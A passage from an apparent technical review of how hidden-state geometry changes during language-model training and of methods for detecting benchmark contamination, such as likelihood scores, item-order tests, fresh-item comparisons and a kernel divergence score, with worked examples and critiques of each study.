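Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during compression. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to use longer contexts. That is plausible, but trivia questions also require stored facts, so the model cannot simply be replacing stored facts with rules during compression.

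Li and colleagues also reproduced all three phases in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Common tokens separated first, which expanded the space. Rare tokens then had to share the existing directions, and the dominant direction grew fastest, which lowered effective rank. When either condition was missing, the space expanded and then levelled off. The phases in large models may therefore result from token frequencies, without any switch from storing examples to learning rules.

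A further experiment showed that the highest-variance directions are not necessarily the most useful. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading axes of the hidden states, SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo-2-7B. Removing the leading axes had little effect. If a leaked item leaves a trace in a low-variance direction, effective rank could easily fail to detect it, and the participation ratio would be even less sensitive.

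### Effective rank after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to turn it into an assistant. Li and colleagues followed effective rank through three such stages in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses to instructions | Rises |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of responses, one preferred to the other | Rises |
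| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, rewarded when a program can confirm them | Falls |

Researchers in one study suggest that rank rises during fine-tuning because the model is memorizing its examples. The evidence is indirect. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining on one set of dialogues. The copies with more pretraining had a lower error on similar dialogues and a higher error on a different dataset. As pretraining increased, their win rate against copies fine-tuned on that other dataset fell from 14% to 9%, and effective rank before fine-tuning rose. This suggests that more pretraining makes a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data, but not that memorizing examples raises the rank.

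As rank fell during reinforcement learning, the model's solutions became less varied. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than before on a set of competition mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, but worse with 256. Li and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational. Their point cloud also consists of general web texts, so it gives one value per model and no information about individual test items.

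### Fine-tuning versus examples in the prompt

A model can also learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. This leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can store the examples in them. If storage had a characteristic effect on dimension, comparing the two methods might reveal it. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025) and *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues) made this comparison using the last token of each prompt, and reached opposite conclusions.

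| | Janapati and Ji | Doimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 5,000 from each of eight datasets | 9,181 questions from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects |
| Estimator | TwoNN | Gride, with the 16th and 32nd neighbours |
| Layers | Average over all layers | Peak, near layer 16 of Llama-3-8B |
| Examples in the prompt | Drawn at random from the dataset | Drawn from a set with five per subject |
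| Dimension after fine-tuning, compared with five examples in the prompt | About 13 lower on average | Higher: 21 against 16.5 |

The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. In Janapati and Ji's experiment, each prompt had its own randomly selected examples, so the vectors could vary with the examples as well as the questions. This could raise the dimension even if the model treated every question the same way. In the other experiment, questions on the same subject probably shared most of their examples. The estimators also measure dimension at different distances, and the two groups fine-tuned their models on different amounts of data.

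In Janapati and Ji's results, dimension did not predict accuracy. Fine-tuning gave the highest average accuracy on all eight datasets but changed the dimension by no more than about 0.6 from its value for the original model with no examples in the prompt. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 67.6% after fine-tuning and 41.4% with five examples.

Janapati and Ji also fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples per dataset for 15 passes through the data, long enough to overfit. Dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later, especially in the late layers. With Llama-3-8B on MMLU, dimension rose throughout, and training accuracy kept improving after validation accuracy had levelled off. The rise in dimension looks like a sign of memorization, but it could not be used to identify which items the model had trained on, because dimension also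 rose on the validation questions and the training and validation curves often moved closely together, as they did for the emotion classifier in *Less is More*.

### Dimension as a model settles on an answer

Dimension also changes from layer to layer within a single pass through the model. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied this in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions. At every layer, they took the last token's vector from the residual stream and from the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately. To find the layer at which a model's answer settled, they used the model's final step to convert each layer's residual vector directly into token probabilities.

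The dimension of the MLP outputs typically rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the network and then fell. Accuracy tended to jump at or just after the peak. The residual stream changed more smoothly. More examples in the prompt lowered the dimension of the last layer's MLP output. This does not contradict Janapati and Ji's finding, which is about the average over all layers.

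Doimo and colleagues found a related change in what the vectors represent across layers. With five examples in the prompt, vectors in the early layers of Llama-3-8B clustered by the question's subject. At layer 4, in 75 of 77 clusters, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject, though the shared examples may have contributed to this. In the second half of the network, vectors clustered more by answer letter, most clearly after fine-tuning.

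The drop in dimension in late layers is thus at least partly a sign that the model is narrowing its options to a few letters, which it has to do whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. A model might settle earlier on a remembered answer, but Joshi and colleagues did not compare seen and unseen questions. They suggest that changes in dimension during training can reveal whether a model is generalizing or only memorizing, but they did not test this in their training experiments, which were on simple arithmetic and comparing years.

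Last-layer dimension was also a poor predictor of accuracy. In the Llama family, models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate, but how strongly varied greatly between datasets. The relationship disappeared among all the models that beat the baseline.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Dimension discards information about where the vectors lie. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used their positions instead. They took two sets of questions, $R$ for reasoning (such as calculating (5+2)×3) and $M$ for recall (such as naming the US capital). At each layer $l$, they subtracted the average last-token vector of one set from that of the other:

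$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x \in M} h^{(l)}(x)$$

A question's score is the position of its vector along $r^{(l)}$. If the average vectors were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for recall, $r^{(l)}$ would be their difference, (2, 0), and only the first coordinate would affect the score.

Every grade-school math problem in GSM8K counted as reasoning, and every factual question in PopQA counted as recall. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the scores from Llama-3-8B and 0.75 with those from Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary.

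Hong and colleagues also changed the hidden states during the test by adding or subtracting a multiple of $r^{(l)}$. Adding it raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 33.5%, and subtracting it raised accuracy on the recall part from 41.1% to 48.3%. Gains for other models ranged from large to none. The direction therefore appears to affect the model's answers, although the experimenters had to know whether a question tested reasoning or recall to choose between adding and subtracting.

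A similar experiment shows why random directions are a useful comparison. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-14B between three types of reasoning. Their chosen directions recovered 40.0% accuracy, while random directions of the same strength recovered 31.7% on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.286).

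### Why question type is different from exposure

Hong and colleagues' direction separates the rows of this table, but a contamination detector has to separate the columns:

| | Test item in the training data | Test item not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recall question | A leaked question about an author's birthplace | A new question about a birthplace that the model learned from an encyclopedia |
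| Reasoning question | A leaked arithmetic problem with its solution | A newly written arithmetic problem |

A model can answer the new birthplace question only by recalling a fact from its training data, and a test of factual knowledge should give it full credit for doing so. A model might recite the solution to the leaked arithmetic problem, but GPT-4o would still rate the problem as one that needs reasoning. A detector that flagged questions on the recall side of the boundary could therefore flag a clean trivia test and miss a leaked mathematics test. Hong and colleagues use "memorization" to mean failing when a familiar problem changes, and they distinguish this from counterfactual memorization.

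One experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to testing whether models have seen the test problems before. It uses GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problems from GSM8K and produces 50 versions of each with different numbers and other details. When they suppressed the reasoning direction, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and mild suppression even raised accuracy on GSM8K slightly. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and were partly answering from memory. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the new versions may also be harder or less familiar in form. Testing it would require repeating the experiment on a model known not to have seen GSM8K.

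The direction may not represent reasoning. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, examined it in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. Initially, prompt length alone separated the two types with an AUC of 0.994. After Nabi matched the lengths more closely, that figure fell to 0.66. A single direction at layer 18 still separated them with an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.991. Almost all of the separation could therefore come from differences in wording between the mathematics problems and the factual questions.

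Nabi then tested whether the direction stays the same after more training, using a public version of the model that someone else had trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. A new direction computed from that version also had an AUC of 1.00, but its cosine similarity with the original direction averaged only 0.45 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 near layer 15. Much of the rest of the geometry changed too. The average cosine similarity between a question's vectors in the two versions was 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last.

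A similarity of 0.45 is far from random, since two unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. Nabi tested each direction only on the version it came from, so it is unclear how well the original direction would work on the retrained model. The test covered only one small model and one retrained version, so it is hard to say how general the result is. An auditor who fits a direction to a base model should at least check it again after post-training.

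Intrinsic dimension can also differ between benchmarks for reasons unrelated to contamination. Sahoo and colleagues measured it with TwoNN on the last prompt tokens at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, using only questions the model answered correctly. The dimension was 20.6 for LogiQA, a test of deduction, 28.5 for the science questions of ARC, and 33.6 for αNLI, in which the model chooses the better of two explanations. An auditor who suspected that LogiQA was contaminated and used αNLI as a clean reference would have found LogiQA's dimension to be 39% lower, and might have taken this as a sign of memorization.

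A linear classifier could identify the type of reasoning from these vectors with 100% accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is about chance. This drop was almost inevitable because each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing the dataset's effect also removed any real effect of the reasoning. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that format explains the entire separation. It shows that comparing whole datasets cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of reasoning. Training a classifier on members and non-members from different sources has the same flaw.

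### Keeping the type of question fixed

To avoid this problem, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for nearly identical prompts that led a model to behave differently. They trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on two artificial tasks. In one, a name always had the same colour during training, so Vicky might always be red. The test prompt gave clues from which the model could infer that Vicky was crimson, so "red" indicated memorization and "crimson" indicated generalization. In the other task, the models added four numbers, but certain pairs of numbers had always come with an arbitrary code instead of the sum during training.

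Huang and colleagues reordered the clues or swapped the first two numbers in prompts until they found pairs in which one version produced the memorized answer and the other produced the generalized one. Classifiers trained on the hidden states could distinguish the two behaviours, much more accurately in deeper layers. Changing selected neurons also changed the behaviour. In GPT-2, this turned 83.7% of memorized answers on the colour task into generalized ones, while the reverse change worked 35.8% of the time.

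This is a much fairer comparison than mathematics against trivia. But the two behaviours always led to different answers, so a classifier on late layers may have been detecting which answer the model was about to give, especially when one was a number and the other a code. On a leaked test item, the remembered answer and the worked-out answer are usually the same, so the classifier could not rely on that difference.

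*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the memorized answers are correct. Reinforcement learning improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even when the rewards are random or wrong. The model had probably seen the problems before, because it could complete many of them from partial prompts. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. They compared the hidden states for leaked questions with those for questions they considered stable.

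They place the decision to retrieve a stored answer at layers 18 to 20. As part of the evidence, they copied the retrained model's MLP activations into the original model, one layer at a time. This restored much of the accuracy gain at layers up to 20, but much less from layer 21 onward. Copying earlier layers also worked well, so the experiment shows more clearly where the effect stops than where it starts. Adjusting specific neurons in these layers could also strengthen or weaken the gain.

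The labels are the main weakness of Yan and colleagues' study. A model's answer can change from wrong to right because the model remembers the answer, or because it has learned to present its solutions in the expected format. The "leaked" group also contains only questions that the original model got wrong, so it is probably harder than the stable group. If the model had seen all of MATH-500, the stable questions had leaked too.

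## Behavioural contamination checks and how well they work

Yan and colleagues had to use changes in the model's answers to guess which questions had leaked. Auditors often don't know which questions leaked either, but they have simpler tools than hidden states. They can search the training data, examine the text and probabilities a model produces, or test it on new questions. A geometric detector is worth building only if it works better than these checks or reveals something they cannot.

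| Check | Access required | Unit judged | Contamination caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Item | Copies and close copies |
| Completion from a partial item | Generated text | Item | Items that the model can recite |
| Perplexity and Min-K% | Token probabilities | Item | Mostly the exact wording |
| Item order | Token probabilities | Whole set | A benchmark file copied in its published order |
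| Agreement among sampled answers | Generated text | Item | Solutions that the model repeats almost unchanged |
| Accuracy on rewritten or new items | Answers, plus the new items | Whole set | Anything that raises the score on the published items only |

### Text overlap

A developer can search the training data for test items. The search usually looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) and outputs the share of an item's n-grams that occur in the data. A 60-token question contains 48 runs of 13 tokens. If the copy in the training data differs in one token near the middle, 13 of those runs no longer match. If every thirteenth token differs, four in all, no runs match, and the search finds no overlap even though the two versions are nearly identical.

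For this reason, Nvidia also looked for paraphrases and translations when it checked the post-training data of its Nemotron 3.5 models against 30 benchmarks. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the benchmarks.

Overlap searches also produce false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. A search will find the passages in almost any training set, even when the questions are absent. Outsiders can rarely run these searches because most developers keep their training data private.

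### Completion from a partial item

An outsider can give a model the beginning of an item and compare the model's continuation with the real ending. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) sampled several continuations of each item and averaged their similarity to the real ending. If three continuations reproduce 90%, 60% and 30% of the real ending, the item scores 0.6.

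One study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Sampling from the model separated these problems from ones outside the fine-tuning set with an AUC of 0.727. The study then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reproducing the endings of the texts, on the theory that it would relearn a text it had already seen faster than a new one. With this extra training, and a likelihood score to guide the rewards, the AUC rose to 0.859. The weights may therefore hold traces of training items that ordinary sampling misses. But the fine-tuning problems were from 2021 to 2024 and the others were from 2025, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

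A model's failure to complete an item is weak evidence that the item is clean, since a model can benefit from an item it cannot recite. Successful completion is stronger evidence of exposure, though Liu and colleagues showed that near-copies and fragments in the training data can be enough for a model to complete an item.

### Perplexity and Min-K%

Likelihood scores look for traces too weak to produce recitation. Training on a text raises the probability that the model gives to its tokens, so an unusually probable text may be a member. Perplexity is $e^{-\bar\ell}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, and a low perplexity suggests exposure. Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few that surprise the model. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, write it as

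$$\text{Min-K}(x) = \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{t \in I_k} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $I_k$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probability. Take a ten-token question and suppose that a leak makes only its two hardest tokens more probable:

| | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eight easy tokens | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Probability of the two hard tokens | 0.05 and 0.02 | 0.2 each |
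| Average log-probability | −1.25 | −0.88 |
| Perplexity | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Min-20% | −3.45 | −1.61 |

The average log-probability rises by 0.37. Min-20% rises more, by 1.84, because it leaves out the eight tokens that did not change. If an unseen question in a very familiar format had a probability of 0.5 for every token, its average log-probability and Min-20% would both be −0.69, so either score would rank it above the leaked question.

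The main weakness of likelihood scores is that a text can be probable because the model saw it or because the text is predictable, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Several methods try to correct for predictability. Zlib divides the log-likelihood by the size of the compressed text, Min-K%++ compares each token's log-probability with the average over the possible tokens at that position, and Ke and colleagues subtract a multiple of the model's uncertainty. All of these are substitutes for comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the text, which would show how much seeing the text raised its probability.

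Reinforcement learning may add a further difficulty because it rewards whole solutions instead of training the model to predict particular tokens. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes likelihood unreliable for detecting which problems were used in training.

### Item order

Oren and colleagues' test has a known false positive rate. A public benchmark is usually a file with its items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than any other order. The auditor joins the items into one text, computes its probability under the model, and repeats this with the items shuffled. With 100 shuffles, the published order has a 1 in 101 chance of having the highest probability by chance alone, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

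A second version can reach much smaller p-values. The auditor splits the file into about 50 blocks and shuffles the items within each one. For each block, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

Oren and colleagues tried this test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. For the three sets that appeared once in the training data, the p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test missed them. For sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In further experiments, the detection threshold was about four copies. That may be low enough in practice, because in the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, scores stayed near the baseline up to about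 ten copies.

The test cannot detect leaks that do not preserve the order, such as paraphrased items or items scattered across different web pages. Its guarantee also fails if the published order is meaningful, for instance because the items are numbered. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of the 57 files in MMLU because they suspected this problem. When they tested four general-purpose models on eight benchmarks, the only p-value below 0.01 was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC. They consider this borderline because they ran many tests.

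### Agreement among sampled answers

A model that has memorized a solution may repeat it almost word for word every time, so an auditor can test for this by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how similar the answers are. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) describes one such check, from 2024, as a search for "peaked output distributions".

Checks that treat similar answers as a sign of contamination can give false positives, because a model also gives similar answers to easy questions. If 19 out of 20 answers agree, the model may have memorized the solution, or there may be only one natural way to write it. Post-training can also make answers more alike without any leak. Li and colleagues found less variety in a model's solutions after reinforcement learning.

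### Old members and new non-members

To measure how well these detectors work, researchers need items known to be in the training data and items known not to be. Few developers publish their data, so many researchers have relied on dates. WikiMIA, a popular test set for detectors, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The labels are almost certainly right for a model trained between those dates, but the two groups of texts also differ in subject and vocabulary.

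Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built detectors that never query a model. One looked for dates in each WikiMIA text and classified the text as a member of the training data if they were all before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 52.3% of the members, while the best published detector, which did use the model, caught 43.2%. A classifier that looked only at which words occurred in the text caught 94.7%.

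The text-only detectors did at least slightly better than the best published results on all eight datasets that Das and colleagues examined. On BookMIA, which compares older books with books from 2023 or later, a word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.914. Yin and colleagues report 0.784 for their best reconstruction method, so that method's success on BookMIA is not good evidence that it detects exposure.

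Another dataset compares scientific papers from February and March 2023, and even this one-month gap leaves differences. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command in the paper template of a conference with a March deadline. The text-only detector caught 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the 2.5% caught by the best published method. If the two sets of papers didn't differ, a detector that ignores the model should catch only 1%.

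Given these results, a high AUC on such a dataset is no evidence of memorization, even for a detector that uses hidden states. The results do not prove that the published detectors relied on dates or topics.

### Exchangeable sets

A fair test needs exchangeable sets, meaning two sets of items that nobody could tell apart from their text alone, so that only exposure in training can separate them. (Oren and colleagues use the same word for items whose order is arbitrary.) Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes three ways to build them:

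- Split a pool of items at random and train the model on one half. This is the only exact method, but it requires control over the training.
- Commission new items that match the originals in style and difficulty.
- Use a held-out part of the corpus that the model trained on. Some corpora change over time, so the text still needs checking for differences.

Likelihood scores are much worse at separating members from non-members when the two sets have more similar distributions. Kwak and Kim tested Pythia-12B on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, whose members and non-members both come from the Pile. On the longest WikiMIA texts, the AUC was 0.658 for average log-probability and 0.678 for Zlib. On MIMIR, both averaged 0.545 across seven kinds of text, and about 0.52 when source code was excluded.

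A score this weak is almost useless for a single item, but it can still reveal exposure when averaged over a whole benchmark. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.60, and its scores for members and non-members are normally distributed with equal variance. The two averages are then 0.36 standard deviations apart. With 164 items in each set, the size of HumanEval, that difference is 3.2 times its standard error, and with 1,000 items it is eight times. Dataset inference methods pool evidence from many items in this way. But pooling magnifies differences in the text as much as differences in exposure, so these methods depend heavily on the two sets being exchangeable.

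Results on simple research models may not carry over to commercial ones. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested two forms of dataset inference and CoDeC, which also tests whole datasets. Their signals became less stable and harder to interpret on specialized post-training data and on models from industry.

### Strong membership inference

A low AUC could mean that the detector is poor or that training leaves only a faint trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* with a detector called LiRA, which needs far too much compute for a normal audit. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web texts, so about half of the models had seen any given text. LiRA compares the target model's prediction error on a text with the errors of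 the reference models that saw it and of those that did not. This comparison is close to the definition of counterfactual memorization, and the random split makes the seen and unseen texts exchangeable.

Among models that saw their training data once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The highest value came from a model with 85 million parameters, and a model with about 1 billion had an AUC of only 0.553, so the AUC did not rise steadily with size. Adding more reference models made almost no difference. Likelihood methods that use less compute are therefore unlikely to do much better on text that a model has seen only once.

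Training text is easier to detect when it is repeated during training. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters for one pass over its full dataset, and LiRA reached an AUC of 0.620. When they trained the same design for two passes over half of the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Popular benchmarks appear on many web pages, so their items may be easier to detect than average web text.

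Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well LiRA identified a training text and how easily the model could reproduce it. Completion checks and likelihood scores may therefore detect different leaked texts.

### OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-Detect*, an October 2026 benchmark by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, extends the comparison to current training methods. It uses the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters and public training data. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on wording and length and, where they could, on date and quality. They also excluded non-members that shared 20% or more of their 13-token runs with the training data. A classifier given only the words had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text, so the two sets are close to exchangeable.

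The benchmark covers pre-training, post-training and a stage between them called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen selection of data. These are the AUCs for some of the 18 methods tested, averaged over the four model sizes:

| Method | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
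| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Completion from a partial item | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Words only, without the model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest methods, performed best, with an overall AUC of 0.68. No method trained on labelled members and non-members beat it. The best trained method fell to 0.61 on a kind of text it had not been trained on, and geometric detectors that also learn from labelled examples may have the same weakness.

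The differences between stages come mostly from the type of data. Three sets of purpose-written mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. The more effective methods averaged an AUC of 0.86 on these sets and 0.59 on the rest. Without these sets, the three stages averaged 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. The number of copies does not explain the pattern, since the general web texts appeared nine times on average and had an AUC of 0.62, while one mathematics set appeared 1.5 times and had an AUC of 0.74.

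This matters for contamination because many benchmarks resemble the purpose-written mathematics. On GSM8K problems from mid-training, Zlib had an AUC of 0.89 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 with the largest one, which leaves a geometric detector little room to improve. The low averages for web text understate how well likelihood works on at least one important benchmark. The effective methods also averaged 0.90 on GSM8K problems from the reinforcement-learning data. This seems to conflict with Gwak and colleagues' argument, although the model may have been trained on some of the same problems earlier.

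Shi and colleagues then removed the matching, and the AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. Poorly matched sets can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

### Accuracy on rewritten and new items

All of the detectors above look for signs that a model has seen the test. Someone who relies on the score needs to know whether it would fall on equivalent new questions, and only a behavioural check, which tests the model on such questions, can show this. Hidden states might show that a model has memorized a question, but not how much that raised its score.

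The easiest approach is to rewrite existing items, as in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the set of altered GSM8K problems that Hong and colleagues used. But the rewritten problems keep the structure of the originals, so a model that has memorized the steps of a solution might still do well on them.

Writing new problems avoids this. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a twin of GSM8K called GSM1k. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without using a language model. After other people had solved and checked them, Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K. They then ran three checks on the match:

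- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release had similar accuracy on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with consistent drops across the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. A small drop could easily be chance, because the difference between scores on test sets of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points for a model with about 80% accuracy. For two sets of 164 items, the margin would be almost 9 points.

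A drop does not prove that test items leaked. Models that gave GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8K.

A model that scores as well on new problems as on old ones may still have been trained on the old ones. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They suspect that a strong enough model can solve new problems equally well even if it has seen the old ones.

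### Correcting for difficulty

Few benchmarks have a twin as carefully matched as GSM1k. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, allow the fresh set to be easier or harder than the original and use other models to correct for the difference. Suppose five reference models score 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% on the fresh set, and 15%, 25%, 37%, 55% and 80% on the original. The original is clearly harder, and a model with 60% on the fresh set should get about 37% on it. If a suspect model gets 60% on the fresh set and 72% on the original, the estimated inflation is

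$$72 - 37 = 35 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting the two scores would give 12 points and miss most of the effect. ConStat fits a smooth curve through the reference models' scores. It then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the models and items to get a margin of error and a p-value.

To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two models in many ways on half of a benchmark or on a rewording of it. They could then measure the true score inflation by comparing scores on the two halves. With newly generated items as the fresh set, ConStat detected 98.4% of the contaminated models, and its estimates closely followed the true inflation. Min-K% detected 70.5%, even though its cut-off had been tuned on items known to be clean.

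The estimated inflation depends on the choice of fresh set. For contaminated models that lost accuracy on reworded GSM8K problems, the estimate was on average 2.28 times as large with new problems as with reworded ones. Rewording alone would therefore have missed more than half of the effect, in line with Opoku and Banahene's finding. A fresh set that differs too much from the original can also distort the estimate. With MathQA as the fresh set for GSM8K, the small model Phi-2 appeared to have 39 points of inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that much of this came from the format, because MathQA required the model to pick an option without first working out the answer.

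None of the 20 well-known reference models did significantly worse on rewordings. Judged against newly generated problems, Mistral-7B's GSM8K score was inflated by an estimated 8 points, which fits the drops that Zhang and colleagues found in the same model family. Like Xiao and Cheng's method, ConStat measures inflation only relative to other models, so it would miss an advantage that all the models share.

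## Scoring a whole benchmark by how fine-tuning changes its geometry

*How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Kernel Divergence Score (KDS), which gives a single number for a whole benchmark. Unlike the behavioural checks, it uses the model's hidden states. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on the benchmark and measures how much the distances between the items' hidden-state vectors change. If they barely change, the model had probably seen the items before fine-tuning.

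### Computing the score

The point cloud has one normalized vector $Z_i$ per item, from the model's final layer. For every pair of items, the auditor turns the squared distance between their vectors into a similarity:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\|Z_i - Z_j\|^2\right)$$

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones have a similarity near 0. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and Choi and colleagues set it to the inverse of the median pairwise distance. A benchmark of 700 items gives a 700 × 700 matrix covering 244,650 different pairs.

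The auditor then fine-tunes the model for one epoch, updating it after every four items, and computes a second matrix $\Phi'$ from the new vectors. Choi and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i,j}\left|\Phi_{ij}\log\frac{\Phi_{ij}}{\Phi'_{ij}}\right|, \qquad E = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}$$

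If $u$ is a pair's squared distance before fine-tuning and $u'$ is its squared distance afterwards, the pair's term in the sum simplifies to

$$\gamma\, e^{-\gamma u}\,|u' - u|$$

This is the change in distance multiplied by a weight that is larger for pairs that started close together. For example, with $\gamma = 1$, a pair at a squared distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. If fine-tuning moves it to 0.8, it contributes about 0.18 before normalization. If fine-tuning moves it only to 0.55, it contributes about 0.03. A pair that starts at 1.5 and also moves by 0.3 contributes 0.07, because its weight is lower.

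The sum is large when fine-tuning changes the geometry a lot. Choi and colleagues expect this for unseen items, since the model has to adapt to them, so memorization should reduce the change. The minus sign reverses the scale so that a higher score means more contamination. The method does not predict whether memorized items have a low or high dimension.

Choi and colleagues argue that seen items move less because the model has "already been exposed to similar data during pretraining". But similar data may not include the test items. A model that has trained on thousands of grade-school word problems might barely change when fine-tuned on a new set, which would then look contaminated.

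### Mixtures with a known share of seen items

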